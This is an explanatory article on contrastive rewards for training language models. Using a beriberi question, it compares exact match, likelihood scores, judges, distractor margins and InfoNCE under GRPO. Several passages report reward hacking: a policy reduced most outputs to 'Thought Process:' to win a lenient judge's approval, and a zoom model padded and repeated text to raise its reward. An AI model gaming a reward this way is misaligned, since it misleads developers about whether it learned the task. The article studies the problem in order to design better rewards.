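# Contrastive rewards: scoring a model's answer against the correct reference and a plausible wrong alternative

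## Rewards, reference answers and wrong alternatives

A contrastive reward is a training signal for a language model. It scores a piece of the model's output by how much better that output fits the correct answer than it fits a particular wrong one. Most rewards based on a known answer use only the correct answer, which is simpler and often good enough. The question "Which vitamin deficiency causes beriberi?" illustrates the ordinary scoring difficulties that motivate adding a wrong answer. Beriberi is a disease of the nerves and heart, and the answer is thiamine, or vitamin B1.

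### How a reward changes a model

A language model receives a text, the prompt, and produces another text, the completion. Here the prompt is the beriberi question, and the completion is everything the model writes in reply, including any reasoning before the answer. The model assigns a probability to every possible completion, and each reply is one draw from that distribution. Reinforcement learning researchers call the model being trained the policy, and training shifts those probabilities.

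In each round of training, the policy produces a completion and a scoring procedure gives it a number, the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters so that completions with a high reward become more likely and those with a low reward less likely. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes this adjustment as the direction in which the parameters have to move to make the completion more probable, multiplied by a number for how good the completion was. If the number is positive, the parameters move in that direction, and if it is negative, they move the opposite way. The update doesn't take into account how the completion earned its number, so one that is rewarded because of luck or a trick becomes more likely just as a sound one does.

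"How good" usually means "better than this policy tends to do on this prompt". Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method in wide use for reasoning models, estimates this by sampling several completions to the same prompt and giving each one an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the policy answers the beriberi question four times, and only one completion gives thiamine. With a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right completion gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If all four had been right, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the round.

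GRPO needs rewards but does not supply them. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the source of the reward, which defines what counts as good, from the optimiser, which determines how far the policy moves in response. GRPO can use rewards based on either human feedback or automatic checks. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare completions and mark the better one, developers train a second model on those comparisons to predict preferences, and its score becomes the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the completion against a known answer or runs the code it contains against tests. Lambert traces the name RLVR to Tülu 3, a training recipe that the Allen Institute for AI published in autumn 2024.

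### Measuring fit to the reference

The reference is the answer that a dataset records as correct for a prompt. For the beriberi question it is the word "thiamine"; for other tasks it may be an image or a document. (Lambert and many others also use the term "reference model" for something different, a frozen copy of the policy that keeps training from drifting too far from its starting point.) A reward that uses a reference needs some measure of how well a completion matches or supports it. This measure is called the fit, and it can be obtained in several ways.

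Exact match is the simplest method. A program extracts the final answer from the completion, compares it with the reference, and gives a reward of 1 if they agree and 0 if they do not. But correct answers can be written in many forms. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 8/5 and 1.6, which are the same number but different strings. "Vitamin B1" would fail against "thiamine" in the same way. Programmers can write rules to catch such cases, but the rules don't cover all of them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports an audit of 226,000 answers that rule-based checkers had rejected, of which 38.5% were correct. The survey also reports that rule-based checkers accept 86 to 93% of correct answers in mathematics, but only 35 to 58% on general science questions, which are closer to the beriberi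 case. Wrong answers seldom pass. However, exact match ignores the reasoning, so a policy that reasons badly and happens to answer "thiamine" still gets the full reward.

The second measure replaces string comparison with the probability that a model gives the reference after reading the completion. Zhou and colleagues keep the policy's reasoning, substitute the reference for the policy's own answer, and compute the probability the policy assigns to it. Suppose the reference is "thiamine" and the policy, after a certain piece of reasoning, would give that answer seven times in ten. Exact match gives a reward of 1 in those seven cases and 0 in the other three, while the probability reward is always 0.7. The average is the same, and Zhou and colleagues prove that when only one string counts as correct, the probability reward makes the estimate of the update less noisy or leaves the noise unchanged.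 *GeneralThinker* (2026) interprets this kind of score as a measure of how well the reasoning supports the true answer under the current policy.

Many designs use the logarithm of the probability, called the log-likelihood, as the reward. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If "thiamine" has two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8, its probability is 0.4. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so its log-likelihood is ln 0.5 + ln 0.8, or about −0.92. A log-likelihood of zero means certainty, and lower values mean the model assigned the answer a lower probability. The choice between probability and log-likelihood matters most when probabilities are small. An answer of a hundred tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a total probability below 0.00003, which is almost no reward, while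 its log-likelihood is a usable −10.5. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about hard questions, where a policy that starts with almost no chance of producing the reference learns almost nothing from the plain probability.

Likelihood is also sensitive to wording. If the policy's reasoning leads up to "vitamin B1", it may give the reference answer "thiamine" a low probability because it was about to use the other name. *RLPR* (2025) reports that the likelihood of the whole answer reacts too strongly to small variations such as synonyms, and averages the token probabilities instead, so that one unexpected token cannot by itself make the score very low. According to Gupta and Joshi, the averaged score ranks a good answer above a bad one about 90% of the time on general questions, as judged by human labels,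 compared with 61% for a rule-based checker and 69% for a checking model. Averaging helps a good deal, but correct paraphrases still get less credit than they should. *RLPR* also notes that the score is high when the policy's answer is similar in meaning to the reference. That is useful when the answer is "vitamin B1", but it may also give too much credit to "riboflavin", a different B vitamin that appears in similar sentences.

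A judge, finally, is a language model that grades completions or compares them. Its prompt contains the question, the completion, usually the reference, and instructions on how to grade. A competent judge knows that vitamin B1 is thiamine, and this is the main reason to use one. The costs are an extra model to run throughout training and a different kind of error. Judges lean towards accepting. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Gupta and Joshi cite a rule-based checker that rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, and a language model that rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. (The lean is not universal: one reward model in the survey accepted only 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones.)

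A lenient judge does more harm during training than these percentages suggest, because the policy can find outputs the judge wrongly accepts and produce more of them. In one run in the survey, 94% of the policy's outputs became only the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing the task better. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), which compares the two kinds of checker in mathematics, also finds that model-based checkers are more accurate on a fixed set of answers but more open to hacking once a policy trains against them.

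### The distractor and the margin

Likelihoods and judges can also reward a completion that is true and on topic but doesn't answer the question. For example, a completion might say only that beriberi comes from a lack of one of the B vitamins, when the reference answer is "thiamine". A lenient judge may well accept this, since thiamine is a B vitamin and nothing in the completion contradicts the reference. The likelihood of "thiamine" also rises after such a completion, because the options have narrowed from every vitamin to a handful. Exact match would catch the missing answer, but it gives no partial credit and is unreliable outside mathematics, as seen in the science figures.

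The sentence about B vitamins raises the likelihood of riboflavin (vitamin B2) as well, and a second measurement can pick this up. Riboflavin here serves as a distractor, a wrong alternative that the reward compares with the reference. The difference between the two measurements is the margin:

margin = fit to the reference − fit to the distractor

The table applies this to four pieces of reasoning, with illustrative probabilities for the answer that follows and the log-likelihood as the fit.

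| Reasoning in the completion | Probability of "thiamine" | Probability of "riboflavin" | Fit to "thiamine" alone | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty: "Many diseases have several causes." | 0.05 | 0.04 | −3.00 | 0.22 |
| Vague: "It comes from a lack of a B vitamin." | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.92 | 0.29 |
| Specific: "It struck people who lived on polished rice, which has lost the vitamin in the bran." | 0.90 | 0.01 | −0.11 | 4.50 |
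| Mistaken: "The typical signs are cracked lips and a sore tongue." | 0.10 | 0.70 | −2.30 | −1.95 |

Scoring against the reference alone gives the vague completion about 70% of the specific completion's improvement over the empty one. The mistaken completion, which describes a riboflavin shortage, also scores higher than the empty one because it mentions a vitamin deficiency. With the margin, the vague completion scores barely higher than the empty one, and the mistaken completion scores below zero.

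If these four completions formed a GRPO group, using the fit to thiamine as the reward would give the vague one an advantage of about +0.59, so the update would make it more likely. Using the margin instead would give it an advantage of about −0.20, so the update would make it less likely.

Comparisons of this kind also suit language models. *PromptNCE* (2026) argues that a model finds it hard to estimate the probability of a single answer because it has nothing to compare that answer with, whereas picking the true answer from a set with distractors lets it judge concrete alternatives. In *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, Lee, Hong and Lee (2026) score each step of a mathematical solution by how far it moves a model towards the correct answer and away from several wrong ones. A step that only makes the correct answer more likely is meant to score lower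 than one that also makes the wrong answers less likely. They used these scores to label data for a model that grades steps, and did not train a policy on them directly.

### What to swap, and who sees it

Riboflavin took the place of the answer in this example, but a designer can put the wrong alternative elsewhere. The designs in use make four kinds of comparison:

- Swap the answer: keep the completion as it is and compare how well it supports "thiamine" with how well it supports "riboflavin".
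- Swap the context: keep the completion as it is and compare how probable it is beside the right context, such as a page about beriberi, with how probable it is beside a wrong one, such as a page about scurvy.
- Swap the target: treat the completion as a description, say of thiamine without its name, and measure whether a reader or a model would pick out thiamine from it rather than riboflavin.
- Compare with other completions: set a completion that concludes "thiamine" against another completion to the same prompt that concludes "riboflavin".

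The last of these is already present in ordinary training. RLHF learns its reward from pairs of better and worse completions, and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) shows that GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards amounts to a weighted contrastive loss, which makes some completions more likely relative to others. GRPO's wrong alternatives are the policy's own mistakes, while in the other designs someone has to supply them.

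It also matters whether the prompt includes the distractor. In the table, the prompt contains only the question, and riboflavin is used only in scoring. A multiple-choice question puts the distractors in the prompt, and the reward is then usually a plain check on the chosen option. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (Guo, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes two shortcuts that this format allows. The policy can guess, with a one-in-four chance of success on four options and one in two on two. It can also eliminate options. If the alternatives to thiamine are obviously absurd, the policy will reject them even when its reasoning about beriberi is wrong, and the reward will reinforce that reasoning. Hiding the distractor removes both shortcuts, because the policy has no list of options to choose from, but it also gives the policy no chance to explain in its reasoning why riboflavin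 is wrong.

Anyone who builds or assesses such a reward therefore needs to know what the margin rewards and how the choice of distractor changes that. In the beriberi case, the sentence about B vitamins earns almost nothing when the distractor is riboflavin. It would earn a large margin against vitamin C, because thiamine is a B vitamin and vitamin C is not. If a careless procedure had chosen "vitamin B1" as the distractor, the reward would penalise completions for supporting the right answer under its other name.

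## What the comparison with a distractor rewards

Replacing riboflavin with vitamin C changes what the beriberi reward pays for, and a little algebra explains why. Split the fit of a completion to an answer into two parts:

fit(completion, answer) = shared(completion) + specific(completion, answer)

The shared part is whatever the completion does for the reference and the distractor alike, and the specific part is the remainder. Subtracting one fit from the other removes the shared part:

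margin = specific(completion, reference) − specific(completion, distractor)

Suppose the fit is the log-likelihood of the completion when the prompt already states the answer. A fluent sentence about the history of vitamins is about as probable after "thiamine" as after "riboflavin", so its fluency and topic cancel when one log-likelihood is subtracted from the other. Length also cancels, because a hundred routine tokens lower both log-likelihoods by the same amount. But a score based on the reference alone would favour short stock phrases.

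The cancellation is exact only when the effect on the two fits is equal. A judge who grades from 1 to 10 and already gives thiamine a 10 cannot raise that grade for good prose, but can still raise riboflavin's from 4 to 5, so better prose lowers the margin. Length can also affect the margin again. If each token adds just 0.01 to the margin, five hundred tokens add 5, which is more than the polished-rice explanation added. The margin also rewards anything that separates the two answers, whether or not it is good reasoning, so a completion can score very well by repeating the word "thiamine".

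### A near distractor and an absurd one

The choice of distractor determines how much the two answers share. The next table uses rounder illustrative log-fits for three completions and adds an absurd distractor, "granite".

| Completion | Fit to "thiamine" | Fit to "riboflavin" | Fit to "granite" | Margin against riboflavin | Margin against granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | −2 | −2 | −9 | 0 | 7 |
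| Right | −0.3 | −3 | −9.5 | 2.7 | 9.2 |
| Wrong | −3 | −0.3 | −9 | −2.7 | 6 |

With riboflavin as the distractor, the vague completion gets no reward, and the wrong completion gets a penalty as large as the right one's reward. With granite, all three get a high reward, because any mention of vitamins makes thiamine a more likely answer than a rock. The granite column hardly varies, so subtracting it adds about 9 to every completion's fit to thiamine. An easy distractor therefore has the same effect as scoring against the reference alone.

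The added 9 does no harm in itself, since GRPO subtracts the group's mean. The damage is in how the completions compare with one another, and it shows best with a fourth completion in the group: an empty one, with log-fits of −4, −4 and −9. These are the resulting advantages:

| Reward | Vague | Right | Wrong | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to thiamine alone | +0.24 | +1.48 | −0.49 | −1.23 |
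| Margin against granite | +0.13 | +1.54 | −0.51 | −1.16 |
| Margin against riboflavin | 0 | +1.41 | −1.41 | 0 |

The first two rows are nearly the same. In both, a vague reply scores higher than an empty one, and so does reasoning that leads to riboflavin. When riboflavin is the distractor, the vague and empty replies tie, and the reasoning that leads to riboflavin scores lowest.

In *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum*, Helm and Gurevych (2026) trained a vision-language model to zoom into images, using a reward that compared the chosen region with a wrong one. When all the wrong regions were easy, the model learned to raise the reward by changing the length of its later text and repeating its earlier words.

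### The margin as a change in odds

The fit in the table runs from completion to answer: how probable is "thiamine" after this reasoning? It can also run the other way: how probable is this reasoning if the answer is thiamine? Bayes' rule connects the two. With everything conditional on the prompt,

p(completion | answer) = p(answer | completion) × p(completion) / p(answer)

Write this once for the reference and once for the distractor, take logarithms and subtract. The term p(completion) appears in both lines and cancels, which leaves

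log p(completion | reference) − log p(completion | distractor) = [log p(reference | completion) − log p(distractor | completion)] − [log p(reference) − log p(distractor)]

The first bracket is the log-odds between the two answers after reading the completion, and the second is the log-odds before. So the margin on the left equals the change in log-odds that the completion causes.

Suppose the model favours thiamine over riboflavin by two to one before any reasoning, a log-odds of 0.69. After the right completion the log-odds are 2.7, or about fifteen to one. The change is about 2.0, so the completion is about seven times as probable if the answer is thiamine as if it is riboflavin. After the vague completion the odds are even, so that completion has moved the model slightly towards riboflavin. A margin of zero in the table means that the model has no preference after the completion, which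 shows that the completion was uninformative only if the odds were also even at the start.

With GRPO, a coherent model would give the same advantages whichever direction the fit is measured in. The starting log-odds are the same for every completion to a prompt, so they shift all the rewards in a group equally.

Coherent here means that all these probabilities come from one joint distribution over answers and completions. Language models only approximate this, because they compute each probability from a separate prompt and nothing in their training forces the results to agree. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, measured how much such results disagree. In one item, the speaker likes "reading social observers", and the candidate favourite authors are Shakespeare and Jane Austen. The researchers computed how much more probable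 the remark was given one author than given the other, and separately how far the remark moved the odds between the two. Bayes' rule requires these numbers to be equal.

Over 6,460 such comparisons, the correlation between the two numbers ranged from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.74 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They agreed on which candidate the evidence favoured in 64 to 76% of cases. The odds also moved too little, with a slope between 0.30 and 0.48 instead of 1. Larger models did better, but Imran and colleagues tested only pre-trained models of modest size, so these figures are weak evidence of how coherent a current frontier model would be.

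Larger models still have the problem, at least up to 70 billion parameters. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) used models' internal activations to read their estimates of an opponent's type during repeated games. Llama 3.1 70B's early updates were about the right size, but they became too small as the games went on. By the tenth round, the correlation between the models' updates and the correct ones had fallen below half its initial value. Rounds of a game are not steps of reasoning, but a long completion is also a long run of evidence, so it would be worth checking for the same drift there. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes related evidence that language models violate the martingale property, which requires that a model's predictions not drift on average as it conditions on its own samples.

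A reward can measure how probable the completion is given each answer, or how probable each answer is given the completion. This design choice matters because the two measures can rank completions differently. CPMI, the step score of Lee and colleagues, is of the second kind because it relies on changes in answer probabilities.

### Raw difference, log-sigmoid and InfoNCE

The simplest reward is the margin itself, which is unbounded. With log-likelihoods, the policy can keep increasing its reward after the answer is right by making an already unlikely distractor even less likely. Raising the probability of the correct answer, thiamine, from 0.9 to 0.99 adds about 0.1 to the margin. Lowering the probability of the distractor, riboflavin, from 0.01 to 0.0001 adds 4.6, although hardly anyone would say this makes the completion that much better.

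The log-sigmoid limits this:

log-sigmoid(margin) = −log(1 + e^(−margin))

When the fits are log-probabilities, this reward equals the log of p(reference) / (p(reference) + p(distractor)), which is the log-probability of picking the reference when the distractor is the only other option. The reward saturates as the margin grows, approaching zero, but stays almost linear when the margin is very negative, so it still penalizes bad mistakes heavily. At a margin of 0, a small gain in margin raises the reward by half that gain. At a margin of 2.7, the reward rises by 6% of the gain, and at 7, by 0.1%.

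InfoNCE extends the contest to K items, the reference and K − 1 distractors:

InfoNCE = log( e^(fit to reference) / average of e^(fit) over all K items )

With K = 2, this is log 2 plus the log-sigmoid of the margin, so the two rewards are equivalent under GRPO. Helm and Gurevych use this two-item form, which has an upper bound of log 2, or about 0.69. The table gives all three forms for the beriberi completions.

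| Form of the reward | Vague | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw margin, riboflavin | 0 | 2.7 | −2.7 |
| Log-sigmoid, riboflavin | −0.69 | −0.07 | −2.77 |
| Raw margin, granite | 7 | 9.2 | 6 |
| Log-sigmoid, granite | −0.0009 | −0.0001 | −0.0025 |
| InfoNCE, riboflavin and granite together | 0.41 | 1.03 | −1.67 |

Against granite the log-sigmoid is practically zero for every completion, including the wrong one. The two-way contest is too easy to tell them apart.

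The last row shows an advantage of InfoNCE when some distractors are bad. Adding granite as a second distractor alongside riboflavin raises each completion's score by almost exactly the same amount, log 3 − log 2, or 0.41. GRPO removes that constant, so the useless distractor does no damage. Averaging the two raw margins would instead weight the granite comparison as heavily as the riboflavin one, giving 3.5, 5.95 and 1.65. InfoNCE avoids this because it exponentiates the fits before averaging, so the best-fitting distractors dominate the denominator. The same property makes it sensitive to a mislabelled distractor such as "vitamin B1", which would fit a correct completion well and dominate the denominator too.

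### Mutual information and the log K ceiling

Papers often justify InfoNCE by its link to mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. For answers and completions, it is the average over a dataset of

log( p(answer | completion) / p(answer) )

If the policy writes the same sentence for every prompt, the mutual information is zero. Mutual information is a property of the whole dataset, because a single prompt with one fixed reference leaves no uncertainty for the answer to reduce.

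The bound requires a completion's true answer to be shuffled with K − 1 answers drawn independently from all the answers in the dataset. InfoNCE is then log K plus the log-probability that the scoring model assigns to the true answer. A probability cannot exceed 1, so InfoNCE cannot exceed log K.

It cannot exceed the mutual information on average either. The best possible scoring model would use the ratio r(answer) = p(answer | completion) / p(answer), because this gives the correct probability for each position in the shuffled set. Its average score is

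average of log r(true answer) − average of log(mean of r over the K items)

The first term is the mutual information. In the second, the mean of r is how many times more probable this set of answers is if one of them belongs to the completion than if all K were drawn at random. The average log of this ratio, taken over sets that do contain a true answer, is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a never-negative measure of the distance between two distributions. The best score is therefore at most the mutual information, and any other scoring model does worse. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) introduced InfoNCE and argued for the bound using an approximation. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) gave the first proof without one.

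The ceiling is low for small sets. Sixteen items allow a score of at most 2.8 nats, and a score of 9.2 nats, the right completion's raw margin against granite, would need almost ten thousand. The score can also fall short of the mutual information when the ceiling is high enough to reach it. Suppose there are four equally common answers and the completion always determines which one is right, so the mutual information is 2 bits. With four items in the set, the ceiling is also 2 bits, but the score averages only 1.32 bits, because in more than half of the sets at least one random draw repeats the true answer and the scoring model has to split its probability among the copies.

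Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, conclude that InfoNCE never reaches the mutual information with finitely many items and should not be used to estimate it. This conclusion holds whenever the mutual information is above zero. They also state a tighter limit, 1.19 bits in this case, but it is wrong. The example above exceeds it, and their proof applies Jensen's inequality in the wrong direction.

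The bound usually doesn't hold for hand-made distractors, because the proof assumes random draws from the same pool as the true answers. A random draw is sometimes correct, whereas a good distractor never is. In the earlier example with four answers, a set of eight in which all seven distractors are wrong gives a score of log₂ 8 = 3 bits, though only 2 bits of information are available. The problem is more obvious with absurd distractors. A policy that wrote the vague sentence for every prompt would convey no information, but it would score 0.69 against granite.

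*Conditional Negative Sampling for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Wu, Mosse and colleagues, 2020) gives a condition under which harder distractors preserve the bound. A designer draws distractors at random only from items whose exponentiated fit is above the pool's average. This enlarges the denominator and lowers the score, which therefore remains a lower bound, though a looser one. Riboflavin may not meet this condition after the completions that do best, so the guarantee can fail for them. If ten answers are equally common in the pool, their average probability after the right completion is at least 0.074, because thiamine alone has 0.74, but riboflavin has only 0.05.

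Losing the bound matters less than the attention it gets in the literature might suggest. Wu and colleagues deliberately loosened it and gained 2 to 5 percentage points on image classification, and Ryu and colleagues found that a much more accurate estimator of mutual information did not produce better image representations. Neither experiment trained a language model with a reward, but both suggest that the choice of negatives matters more than the accuracy of the estimate. Helm and Gurevych did not want the bound, because maximising mutual information would have pushed their model to vary where it zoomed, even though most images had one right region.

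When the goal is mutual information, the negatives should come from the model's own distribution. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) want a policy's written reasoning to be informative about its output. They compare the probability of an output given its own reasoning with its average probability across all sixteen reasoning samples in the GRPO group. All sixteen come from the same policy and prompt, so the lower bound on mutual information holds.

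### What GRPO keeps of the reward

Suppose every reward in a group rises by the same amount b. The mean rises by b, the standard deviation stays put, and in

advantage = (reward + b − (mean + b)) / standard deviation

the two b's cancel. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, point out that advantages are invariant to shifting the rewards and also to scaling them. Anything that depends only on the prompt therefore drops out: the log K in InfoNCE, the starting log-odds in the Bayes identity, and the general rarity of the word "riboflavin".

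A term drops out only if it is the same for every completion in the group, and two cases are easy to get wrong. The first is drawing a fresh distractor for each completion. If the vague completion is scored against granite and the right one against riboflavin, their margins are 7 and 2.7, and the update favours the vague one. All completions to a prompt should therefore be scored against the same distractors. The second is a constant that only some completions receive. Helm and Gurevych add their contrastive term only when the answer is correct, so the log 2 inside it acts as a bonus for correct answers that used the zoom. Without the log 2, the term could never be positive, and using the zoom would lower the reward.

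The scaling is more troublesome. Vojnovic and Yun show that in a group of two, the advantages are +1 and −1 whatever the gap between the rewards. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) works out a similar case for a group of eight in which seven rewards are equal and one is higher by the smallest possible step. With the sample standard deviation, the higher reward gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get −0.35, the same as for one full success and seven failures.

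Saturated rewards routinely produce such groups. The log-sigmoid scores against granite differ by less than 0.0025, but after we divide by their spread, the advantages are +0.26 for the vague completion, +1.08 for the right one and −1.33 for the wrong one. The vague completion's advantage is now positive, whereas it was negative under the raw margin in the same group of three.

Differences this small are also easy to disturb. If the vague completion's log-fit to granite were −7.5 instead of −9, the model would be giving an absurd answer a probability of 0.0006 instead of 0.0001. The fit to beriberi would be unchanged, but the completion's advantage would fall from +0.26 to −1.14. With the raw margin as the reward, the advantage would fall less, from −0.30 to −0.85.

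*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats the reward as true quality plus noise. When the completions in a group are almost equally good, most of the spread in their rewards is noise, and dividing by that spread amplifies the noise to the scale of real differences in quality. According to *RAGEN-2* (2026), the lower limit on the noise in a prompt's update is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards, so with a fixed amount of noise, halving the standard deviation of the rewards quadruples that limit.

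One remedy is to leave out the division by the standard deviation, as the GRPO variant Dr. GRPO does. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the treatment of the standard deviation alters what the policy optimises, while subtracting the mean does not. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality* tested the change on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a learned preference reward, which is continuous and noisy. Without the division, the win rate rose from 48.7 to 52.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instructions, and from 61.1 to 68.1% on creative writing. Removing the division made little difference with right-or-wrong rewards in mathematics. A likelihood margin against a distractor is continuous and noisy in the same way as the preference reward, though these experiments did not use one.

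*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* instead divides by the spread of the whole batch. If the distractor were riboflavin for half the groups in a batch and granite for the other half, the log-sigmoid advantages in the granite groups would shrink to less than 0.002, and those prompts would have almost no influence on the update.

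## Scoring a completion by how likely it makes the right and the wrong answer

A margin that swaps the answer needs two numbers for each completion, one for the correct answer, "thiamine", and one for the wrong answer, "riboflavin". Most published training runs with likelihood rewards compute only the number for the correct answer. Their results still matter for a contrastive reward because the number for the wrong answer has the same problems with length and wording.

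### Four ways to score the reference

The reference-only rewards of 2025 and 2026 all replace the policy's own answer with the reference. They differ in how they combine the probabilities of the reference's tokens.

| Reward | How it combines the token probabilities | "Thiamine", two tokens at 0.5 and 0.8 | An answer of 100 tokens at 0.9 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability (VeriFree) | Product | 0.40 | 0.00003 |
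| Average probability (RLPR) | Mean | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Log-probability | Sum of the logarithms | −0.92 | −10.5 |
| Average log-probability | Mean of the logarithms | −0.46 | −0.11 |

VeriFree, the method of Zhou and colleagues, raised a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 33.3 to 46.9% on MMLU-Pro, a test that covers many subjects. Training with a language model as the checker reached 47.0%. Swapping one answer for another can change the tokens before it, because a tokeniser may treat the last character of the tag that opens the answer differently depending on what follows. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by ending the reasoning just before that character. Computing a margin requires the same precaution when the distractor is swapped in.

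*RLPR* averages the token probabilities to limit the effect of one unexpected token. In the paper's example, a three-token reference has probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. Raising the first to 0.05 increases the product fivefold, from 0.0063 to 0.0315, but the mean only from 0.54 to 0.55. Training Qwen2.5-7B with the likelihood of the whole sequence instead of the mean reduced accuracy from 55.4% to 33.5% on TheoremQA, a set of science problems that call for theorems, and from 56.5% to 34.2% on Minerva, a mathematics benchmark.

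The mean has a weakness too. Once the first token of "thiamine" is in place, the rest is easy to predict, whatever the reasoning said. If reasoning that leads to riboflavin leaves the first token at 0.05 and the second is near 1, the mean is still about 0.52. *RLPR* subtracts the score that the reference gets with no reasoning at all:

reward = score with reasoning − score without reasoning, clipped to lie between 0 and 1

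Leaving this step out lowered scores by 2.7 points on TheoremQA and 2.4 on Minerva. The subtraction alone can't explain the drop in a group-relative method, because the no-reasoning score is the same for every completion to a prompt and cancels out of the advantages. The clipping does change the advantages, because it gives zero to every completion that makes the reference less probable than it is without reasoning, so a slightly unhelpful completion and a badly mistaken one get the same reward.

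### Probability against log-probability

Zhou and colleagues argue against using the log-probability as the reward. When a reward is computed from the policy's own probabilities and the update accounts for this, the update has two parts. One makes well-scored reasoning more likely, and the other trains the policy to write the reference answer after that reasoning. VeriFree weights the second part by the probability of the reference answer, so the weight shrinks when the reasoning leads to a different answer. With the log-probability, the weight is always 1. In their example, the reasoning arrives at seven apples when the right answer is six, and the log-probability objective still trains the policy to write "six".

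*GeneralThinker* uses the log-likelihood as its reward but treats it as a constant during the update, which leaves out the second part. In its comparison, models trained with this reward scored about the same as models trained with a right-or-wrong reward on mathematics and science (31.49% against 31.48%) and higher on general benchmarks (36.37% against 34.56%).

The most thorough comparison comes from Kwiatkowski and colleagues, who trained two models of about three billion parameters, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, on two datasets with short answers and two with long ones. The table gives their results for Llama on MATH, a set of competition problems, and on a collection of mathematical proofs. Perplexity measures how improbable the reference is under the model, so lower is better. It is very high when the model puts nearly all its probability on a wrong answer.

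| Training | MATH, most likely answer (%) | MATH, sampled answer (%) | MATH, perplexity | Proofs, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward | 42.7 | 41.4 | 13.87 | – |
| Probability | 44.2 | 41.4 | 7.14 | 3.62 |
| Average probability | 44.0 | 38.4 | 2.95 | 3.05 |
| Log-probability | 43.3 | 34.7 | 2.21 | 3.04 |
| Supervised training on the answers, no reasoning | 14.4 | 10.0 | 2.63 | 3.04 |

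On short answers, the choice of reward makes little difference when the policy gives its most likely answer. Across both models and both short-answer datasets, likelihood rewards beat the right-or-wrong reward in 14 of 16 comparisons, usually by less than two points. When answers are sampled instead, the ranking of the rewards changes, and log-probability scores almost seven points lower than plain probability on MATH. Kwiatkowski and colleagues think that policies trained on log-probability spread probability across more answers. The logarithm heavily penalizes confident mistakes, so the policy keeps some probability on every plausible answer, and sampling picks a wrong one more often.

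Plain probability doesn't work as a reward for long answers, because the probability of a whole proof is practically zero. Training with it left the perplexity unchanged at 3.62. Training with log-probability lowered the perplexity to 3.04, but only by removing the reasoning, which shrank from 474 tokens to 9, including formatting. This was in effect supervised training on the proofs, which gave the same perplexity. Even before training, longer reasoning was correlated with a lower log-probability of the right answer, so the reward favoured shorter reasoning from the start. Penalties that kept the reasoning long made the results worse.

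These runs also help interpret the 22-point effect in *RLPR*. On MATH, averaging the token probabilities brought no gain over taking their product, but on the proofs the model learned only with averaging. Averaging seems to help mainly because references can be long. VeriFree was designed for short ones, and *RLPR* reports that Zhou and colleagues kept only answers of fewer than seven tokens.

### CPMI, a difference of two gains

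All these scores judge the reasoning as a whole. A designer can also measure how much each part of the reasoning changes the probability of the reference. *A²TGPO* (2026) trains agents that use tools over several turns. It rewards each turn before the last by the change it makes to the policy's length-normalised probability of the right answer, and rewards the last turn for the outcome.

A gain of this kind also rewards work that ends in a wrong answer. In *CIGPO* (2026), which applies the idea to agents that read evidence, the gains in a run totaled 4.06 on average when the run ended in a correct answer and 2.10 when it ended in a wrong one. *CIGPO* notes that the difference may partly reflect easier questions in the correct runs. Some of the 2.10 may be deserved reward for finding relevant evidence, but scoring with the reference alone can't distinguish that from reward for text that makes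 every candidate answer more likely.

Contrastive pointwise mutual information (CPMI), the step score of Lee and colleagues, subtracts the gain of the wrong answers:

score(step) = [log p(reference | question, step) − log p(reference | question)] − average over M distractors of [log p(distractor | question, step) − log p(distractor | question)]

The first bracket is the pointwise mutual information between the step and the reference, which is mutual information for a single case instead of an average over cases. Suppose "thiamine" starts at a probability of 0.05 and "riboflavin" at 0.04. The step "It comes from a lack of a B vitamin" raises them to 0.40 and 0.30. The gains in log-probability are 2.08 and 2.01, and the score is 0.06. The mistaken step about cracked lips raises thiamine to 0.10 and riboflavin to 0.70, so its score is 0.69 − 2.86, or −2.17. The first bracket alone would reward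 both steps. With one distractor, the score is the change in log-odds from the previous section, and with several it is the average of these changes.

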